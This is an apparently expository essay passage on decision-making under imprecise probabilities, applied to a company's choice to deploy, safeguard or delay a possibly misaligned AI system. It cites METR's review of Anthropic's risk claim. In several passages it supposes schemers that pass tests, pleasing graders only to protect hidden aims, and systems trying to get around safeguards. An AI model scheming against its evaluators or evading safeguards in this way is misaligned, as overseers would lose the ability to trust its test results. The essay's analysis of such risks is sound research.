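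In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, as the blogger thezvi summarised it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because it trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. It thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not sure that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

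That judgement is reassuring about present models but offers very little reassurance about much more capable ones, because the main reason for it would no longer apply to them. It also concerns the risk of catastrophe, which can be low even if misalignment is common. For example, a system that wants to fill storage with digits of pi does little harm if it cannot bypass a password.

The company can express such doubts with the same kind of mixture it used earlier. Suppose it gives half the weight to the view that a far more capable system would be like one more case from the hypothetical 20, and has no view about the other half. Its range for the probability of misalignment widens from 0.14–0.23 to about 0.07–0.61. Examining more systems like the present ones would narrow only the first half of the mixture.

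### Partial identification

Econometricians call a quantity point-identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value, and partially identified if such data would still leave a range of possible values. The second term is associated with the economist Charles Manski.

For example, suppose the examination of 20 systems never detects schemers. The 3 systems that failed are misaligned, but any of the other 17 might be too, so the imprecise Dirichlet model gives the next system a probability of misalignment from 3/22 to 22/22, or 0.14 to 1. If researchers examined 2,000 systems in the same way and 300 failed, the range would be 0.15 to 1. The extra systems help to determine the lower end, but the upper end stays at 1 until someone finds a test that schemers fail.

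Sceptics about estimates of AI catastrophe can make a similar argument on a larger scale. An asteroid's probability of hitting the Earth is well defined even without a record of similar impacts, because routine observations bear on its orbit and rival scientists agree on the mechanics. With advanced AI, people disagree about the mechanism. The theory that systems will be deceptive and the theory that institutions will keep them in check may both predict everything seen so far, so the record doesn't change the odds between them. The same news may even move the two camps in opposite directions. If a new model finds thousands of security flaws, one camp sees a dangerous capability and the other sees software becoming safer. Each person's final probability then mostly reflects the theory they started with.

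The natural reply is that there is plenty of relevant evidence, but people find it hard to use. People who argue about AI catastrophe support their positions with facts about algorithms, economics and politics, and their opponents dispute those facts or cite others. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could surely make a lot of progress by following up all of this evidence.

Both sides have a point, because the amount of evidence matters less than whether the rival theories predict it differently. Moving the coin once does more to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" than any number of ordinary training levels. In the table of tests, four results with likelihood ratios of 10 to 1 raised the probability to 0.91 even under the most pessimistic function the ratio limit allows. The argument from partial identification is therefore strong against trying to learn about goals by watching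 systems do well at what they were trained to do, but weaker as a claim about what anyone could ever learn. Before Højmark and colleagues devised their method, someone could have claimed that reward-seeking and good intentions were impossible to tell apart by behaviour, and on ordinary tasks that is still true.

People who disagree can make progress by agreeing in advance on what each possible result would mean. A system with any of the 100 reward goals or 800 long-term aims would be expected to side with its grader, so another test of that kind would not help to separate the two groups. Højmark and colleagues note that a model which pleases graders only to protect some other aim has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect what it cares about. One could try to convince a system that a grader will keep scoring its work but that nobody will ever use the scores to change or restrict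 it. A system that values high marks should presumably keep trying to earn them, while a schemer should lose interest unless it suspects a test.

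## Choosing what to do when credences about AI goals are imprecise

The company must choose between deploying its system, deploying it with safeguards such as human approval for risky actions, and delaying. Safeguards slow the system down, so they reduce both the benefit if it is aligned and the harm if it is not. The values below are invented, and *p* is the probability that the system is misaligned.

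| Option | Value if aligned | Value if misaligned | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy | +10 | −100 | 10 − 110*p* |
| Deploy with safeguards | +4 | −10 | 4 − 14*p* |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company has a single credence, it can choose the option with the highest expected value. The first two options are equally good when 10 − 110*p* = 4 − 14*p*, which gives *p* = 6/96, or 0.0625. Safeguards and delay are equally good when *p* is 4/14, or about 0.286. The company should therefore deploy if *p* is below 0.0625, use safeguards if it is between 0.0625 and 0.286, and delay if it is higher.

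A credal set can contain probability functions on both sides of these switching points. Suppose the company's set includes every probability of misalignment from 0.05 to 0.9. At 0.05, the expected value of deploying is 4.5 and that of safeguards is 3.3. At 0.9, the values are −89 and −8.6. Delay is worth 0 at every probability. Several rules exist for choosing in this situation.

- Maximality rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every function in the set.
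- E-admissibility allows an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one function in the set.
- The worst-case rule, also known as Γ-maximin, finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and selects the option whose lowest value is highest.
- The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected values.

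Each of the three options is best at some credence between 0.05 and 0.9, so E-admissibility and maximality both allow all three. The worst-case rule selects delay, because its worst case is 0, compared with −8.6 for deploying with safeguards and −89 for deploying without them. The Hurwicz rule also selects delay if the best and worst cases get equal weight. It selects deploying with safeguards only if the best case gets more than about 72% of the weight, and deploying without them only above about 98.5%.

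### Where the rules come apart

Maximality and E-admissibility agree here but can differ. Suppose the safeguards are more expensive and less effective, so that using them is worth +1 if the system is aligned and −12 if it is not. Deploying then beats them when *p* is below about 0.093, and delay beats them when *p* is above about 0.077. E-admissibility rules them out because they are not the best option at any value of *p*. Maximality still allows them because neither alternative beats them across the whole range.

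E-admissibility seems to give the right answer here. If the company deployed with probability 0.11 and otherwise delayed, its expected value would be 1.1 if the system is aligned and −11 if it is not, which is better than using the poor safeguards either way. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) makes a similar argument against maximality and shows that no such lottery can beat an E-admissible option under every probability function. The argument matters less if the company would never use a lottery to decide whether to deploy.

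The worst-case rule can even select the one option that E-admissibility excludes. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with two states, each with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. One option pays 1 in the first state, another pays 1 in the second, and a third pays 0.4 in both. The third has the highest worst-case expected value, 0.4 compared with 0.25 for each of the others. But whatever the probabilities are, at least one of the first two has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so the third is never best and E-admissibility excludes it.

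None of these three rules exposes the company to a Dutch book if the company accepts only bets that the rule ranks strictly above not betting. As Schervish and colleagues explain, if a collection of bets loses money in every state, then every function in the set gives the collection a negative expected value. At least one of the bets must then have a negative expected value under that function, so the rule would not rank that bet strictly above not betting.

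### The decision before and after testing

The three uniform priors gave probabilities of misalignment from 0.5 to 0.99. The whole range is above 0.286, so delay is best under every probability function and all the rules select it. The company would therefore delay whether it counted single goals, counted kinds of goal, or used the set. The half-and-half mixture and the ratio limit of 10 also lead to delay. Only the vacuous set leaves the decision open under maximality and E-admissibility.

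Evidence can make it matter whether we represent ignorance with imprecise credences or a uniform prior. The table below uses the earlier tests, which an aligned system is ten times as likely to pass as a misaligned one.

| Tests passed | Misalignment, ratio limit of 10 | Maximality allows | Worst-case rule selects | Uniform prior over goals selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.999 | Delay | Delay | Delay |
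| 1 | 0.50 to 0.99 | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 2 | 0.09 to 0.91 | Safeguards or delay | Delay | Delay |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.50 | Any of the three | Delay | Safeguards |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.09 | Deploy or safeguards | Safeguards | Deploy |
| 5 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |

The rules agree when there is very little favourable evidence or a lot of it, but they disagree after two, three or four tests, which is probably when a company would most want advice. After three or four tests, the company that started with a uniform prior is less cautious than the one that follows the worst-case rule, even though the uniform prior gave misalignment a probability of 0.99.

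After two tests, the expected value ranges from about −90 to 0.1 for deploying and from about −8.7 to 2.7 for safeguards. The same *p* determines both values, and safeguards have the higher value under every function in the set, so the company can rank the two options even though the ranges overlap. A rule that compares only the ranges, which Troffaes calls interval dominance, would still allow deploying.

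### Two bets that together guarantee a gain

Elga's objection to credal sets is that there is no plausible rule for acting on them. He imagines offering someone two bets, one right after the other. Here, the bets can be about whether the company's system is misaligned.

- Bet A loses $10 if the system is misaligned and wins $15 if it is aligned.
- Bet B wins $15 if the system is misaligned and loses $10 if it is aligned.

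The company knows both offers are coming, cares only about the money, and will learn nothing about the system in between. If it accepts both bets, it gains $5 whatever happens. With a single credence, it accepts A if *p* is below 0.6 and B if *p* is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. But if *p* ranges from 0.05 to 0.9, each bet has a positive expected value for some values of *p* in that range and a negative one for others. Maximality and E-admissibility appear to allow the company to refuse A and then refuse B, which leaves it with nothing instead of a certain $5. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would never do this, though he admits he has no further argument for this premise.

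Elga considers several ways to avoid the problem, including betting according to the midpoint of the range, but he thinks this is no less arbitrary than having a single credence. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) adds that the midpoint rule is worse than he had claimed, because Sarah Moss had shown that it can lead to bets that match no single probability function. This happens with the three uniform priors if the prior for "aligned or misaligned" spreads its 0.5 for misalignment evenly over the 990 misaligned goals. The midpoints are then about 0.255 for alignment, 0.525 for scheming and 0.298 for the other misaligned goals, which add up to about 1.08. A company following the midpoint rule would pay almost $108 for three tickets, exactly one of which would pay $100.

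Another proposal is that acting narrows the set of credence functions. When the company refuses A, it discards the functions under which A was a good bet, so its range for *p* becomes 0.6 to 0.9 and it accepts B. Elga objects that this changes a person's opinion without new evidence. Someone unsure whether it will rain would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, and confident of dry weather by putting on a suede jacket. Similarly, the company would become more confident that its system was misaligned just because it decided to delay.

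The company could instead keep its credences unchanged and plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she decides whether to take B, her possible gains and losses are the same whether she refused A or was never offered it. Elga argues that rationality therefore can't require her to accept B in one case but not the other. If breaking a plan costs her nothing, he sees no more reason for a rule against it than for a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to a rule that judges the sequence of choices as a whole.

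In a forum discussion of Elga's paper, one commenter suggested treating the bets as a single choice among taking A, taking B, taking both and taking neither. Taking neither is worse than taking both whatever the system is like, so the company can rule it out. That is sensible if the company can commit itself in advance, but in Elga's case it never gets to choose directly between taking both and taking neither. Chandler points out that refusing both bets does not violate the ordinary principle against choosing a dominated option, because that principle applies only to options available at the same time.

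The worst-case rule avoids the problem if the company thinks ahead. If it has accepted A, it would accept B too, because both bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst-case expected value of −7.5. If it has refused A, it would also refuse B, which has a worst-case expected value of −8.75, and end up with nothing. Knowing this, it accepts A and then B. Chandler proves that the worst-case rule always leads to accepting at least one bet under fairly weak conditions, including that the person is certain of remaining rational and remembers the first choice. He also proves that E-admissibility and maximality can still permit refusing both bets under the same conditions. In the errata, Elga accepts that the worst-case rule escapes his original argument.

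Moss thinks the solution lies in how people make up their minds. In her view, as Lennertz (2022) explains in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, someone with an imprecise credence has to identify with a precise one in order to act. The person can later identify with another, but doing so quickly is usually hard, so refusing two bets in a row would usually be irrational. Lennertz suggests that identifying with a credence means accepting a claim about probabilities as a basis for decisions, which a person can do without believing the claim.

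In Moss's example, someone cannot tell whether their elderly mother would be happier living with them or with a sister in a distant city. One day they lean towards their own home, so they refuse to trade five bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next morning they lean towards the sister's home, so they refuse to trade 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both trades would have gained them a ticket, but changing their mind overnight does not seem irrational.

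This is persuasive for a family decision but less so for a company, where different people might make the two choices months apart. The company might refuse a profitable contract because its system could be misaligned, and then refuse to pay for defences because the system could be aligned. It can avoid this by writing down a policy that covers both choices. Bradley and Steele think Elga assumes too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also note that if his argument worked, a similar one would show that no two goods are ever incomparable in value, which seems too strong a conclusion.

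### What accepting a bet reveals

Another objection is that nobody really has imprecise credences about AI catastrophe. Suppose we offer a bet to someone who claims to have no idea how likely it is. They win a billion dollars if advanced AI does not kill everyone, and pay one cent if it does. Nobody could collect after a real catastrophe, so we have to imagine the AI in a separate world that can't affect the people betting. Almost anyone would take the bet, so according to the objection, they must have a probability in mind after all.

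Accepting this bet shows only that the person gives survival a probability above about 1 in 100 billion. Someone whose set runs from 0.1 to 0.95 would accept it too, because it has a positive expected value under every function in the set. Finding a single credence requires a price at which the person switches from buying a $100 ticket on survival to selling it, and someone with a set may have no such price.

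If we forced the person to either buy or sell at every price, they might switch at $40 one day and at a different price the next. They might also regard both choices as permissible over a wide range of prices. A single forced choice also cannot distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options. We can tell these apart only by improving one option slightly and seeing whether the person now prefers it.

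The deployment decision is a kind of bet, so it is evidence of the company's credences. If the company has a single credence in misalignment and deploys with safeguards, we can infer only that this credence is between 0.0625 and 0.286. If it instead has a set of credence functions and chooses by E-admissibility, we can infer only that at least one function in the set assigns misalignment a credence in that interval.

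### What complete class theorems rule out

The complete class theorems make a stronger case for acting as if one had a single credence, because they require a whole policy, not just a single bet, to be best under some probability function. Refusing both of Elga's bets fails this test because *p* would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, which is impossible. Choosing the poor safeguards when a lottery over the other options is available also fails it.

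The company can pass the test by checking that at least one function in its set supports its whole plan. But as DiGiovanni pointed out, the theorems do not determine which function to use. Deploying with safeguards passes at *p* = 0.1, and delaying passes at any *p* of 0.286 or higher.

They do count against some uses of the worst-case rule. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the system is aligned and another pays $100 if it is misaligned. With *p* between 0.05 and 0.9, their worst-case values are $10 and $5. A fair coin toss that determines which ticket the company gets is worth $50 under every credence function. Under the worst-case rule, the company would therefore give up as much as $40 to exchange the first ticket for the toss. No single credence justifies preferring the toss to both tickets, because at least one of them must be worth $50 or more. A defender can answer that the toss is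 attractive because it removes the dependence on an unknown probability, and that people prefer the known odds in Ellsberg's urn for the same reason. The two sides disagree about whether that is a good reason.

### Paralysis and the worst case

Critics of the worst-case rule say that when a set is wide enough, every ambitious action looks disastrous. With the vacuous set, the company would always delay. The range for misalignment would stay at 0 to 1 no matter how many of these tests the system passed, so deploying would always have a worst-case value of −100 and safeguards −10. This problem comes from combining the rule with a set that test results cannot narrow. With a ratio limit of 10, the worst-case rule recommends safeguards after four tests and deployment after five.

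The rule also favours delay here because delay has a value of 0 in both columns of the table. Suppose that if the company waits, a rival will sell its customers a more dangerous system, so delay is worth −30 whatever the company's own system is like. The worst-case values are then −89 for deploying, −8.6 for safeguards and −30 for delay, and the rule selects safeguards. Maximality also excludes delay, because safeguards are now better than delay under every function. Imprecision about the system's goals therefore does not establish that delay is the cautious choice, because that also depends on what happens during the delay.

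A more serious problem is that the worst-case rule can make people pay to avoid information, as Elga notes in his errata. In the earlier scan example, the company tossed a coin to choose between two systems, exactly one of which is aligned. Suppose it also owns a ticket that pays $100 if it chose the aligned one. The ticket is worth $50 before the scan, but its worst-case value afterwards would be $0, so the company would then sell it for $40. If it foresees this, it should be willing to pay up to $10 to avoid seeing the scan. This makes the rule unattractive for companies that are supposed to investigate their systems.

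### Objections to maximality

Maximality leads to a different kind of paralysis by allowing every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Williamson's objection that incomparable options would leave people unable to decide, and replies that representing such options is one of the purposes of credal sets. That answers the objection as a point about belief, but the company still has to choose what to do. If it has a commercial reason to deploy, it might do so and truthfully say that maximality permits it.

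The company could add a second rule to choose among the permitted options. The philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, as Schervish and colleagues describe it, first applies E-admissibility and then other considerations, such as security, which is how bad the worst outcome could be. With *p* between 0.05 and 0.9, all three options are E-admissible and delay is the most secure. Together, the two rules exclude the poor safeguards, which are never best, and give the company a reason not to choose the riskiest permitted option. The company would have to justify the second rule separately, because it doesn't follow from the credal set.

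In 2026, critics also argued that maximality discards the information that sets of probability functions were supposed to preserve. In the earlier example, a person's probability that an AI pause would reduce existential risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65. Suppose this person must support a pause, oppose it or do nothing. If support has a positive expected value at 0.65 and a negative one at 0.45, and opposition has the reverse, maximality allows all three options. It would also allow all three if the set contained only the two endpoints. Critics compare this to motivated reasoning, because one can defend any option by finding a plausible function that favours it, without asking how plausible that function is compared with the others.

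Part of this objection arises because expected values change linearly with probability. If one option is better than another at both ends of a range, it is also better everywhere in between, so checking the ends doesn't give them extra weight. The middle can still matter under E-admissibility. If the company's set contained only 0.05 and 0.9, E-admissibility would exclude safeguards because they are best only between those values, but maximality would still allow them.

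How far the range extends on each side of 0.5 can also still inform later decisions, because it determines how much new evidence would settle the person's view of a pause.

The criticism is stronger when an option is permissible only because of functions near the edge of the set. Deploying without safeguards is best only when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.0625, which is about 1.5% of the company's range. If the company raised the lower end of the range from 0.05 to 0.07, using safeguards would beat deploying without them under every function. The evidence does not clearly distinguish between these two values, yet the choice between them determines whether deploying without safeguards is permissible, even though that option has an expected value of −89 at the upper end of the range.

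Concluding that deploying has only 1.5% of the support would treat equal intervals of probability as equally important, which amounts to a uniform prior over *p*. On a log-odds scale, the same interval covers about 4.6% of the range. A less committal response is to check whether an option stays permissible when the set changes slightly. Elga describes a related proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who give each probability function a degree of reliability and apply the worst-case rule only to those that are reliable enough. This requires a threshold for reliability, but it makes the judgement about the edges of the set explicit.

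### When imprecision changes the decision

For the three original options, imprecision about the system's goals matters only if the range for *p* includes values on both sides of 0.0625 or 0.286. If the range is 0.3 to 0.99, delay is the best option at every value in it. A range of 0.25 to 0.32 leaves the company undecided between safeguards and delay, even though it is much narrower. Before arguing about whether the right credence in misalignment is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.99, people should check whether the answer would change their choice.

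The switching points also show how much the company would have to know about training. With 10 aligned goals out of 1,000, deploying with safeguards is better than delaying only if the average aligned goal is more than about 248 times as probable as the average misaligned one. Deploying without safeguards is best only if this ratio is more than 1,485. A company that is confident the ratio is below 248 should delay, even if it has no idea whether the ratio is 1 or 100.

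Higher stakes can rule out an option without any change in credences. If deploying a misaligned system were worth −1,000 rather than −100, the first switching point would fall from 0.0625 to about 0.006. With *p* between 0.05 and 0.9, deploying with safeguards would then have a higher expected value than deploying without them under every credence function. The company would still have to choose between safeguards and delay, because the switching point between those two would remain at 0.286, inside that range.

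Better options can settle that choice too. If the company improved its safeguards until using them was worth +5 with an aligned system and only −0.4 with a misaligned one, they would be the best of the original three options at every *p* from 0.05 to 0.9. Their expected value would be 4.73 at *p* = 0.05, compared with 4.5 for deploying without them, and 0.14 at *p* = 0.9, slightly better than delay. The company could then act without narrowing its credences, though it would need good evidence that the safeguards work on a misaligned system, including one that is trying to get around them.
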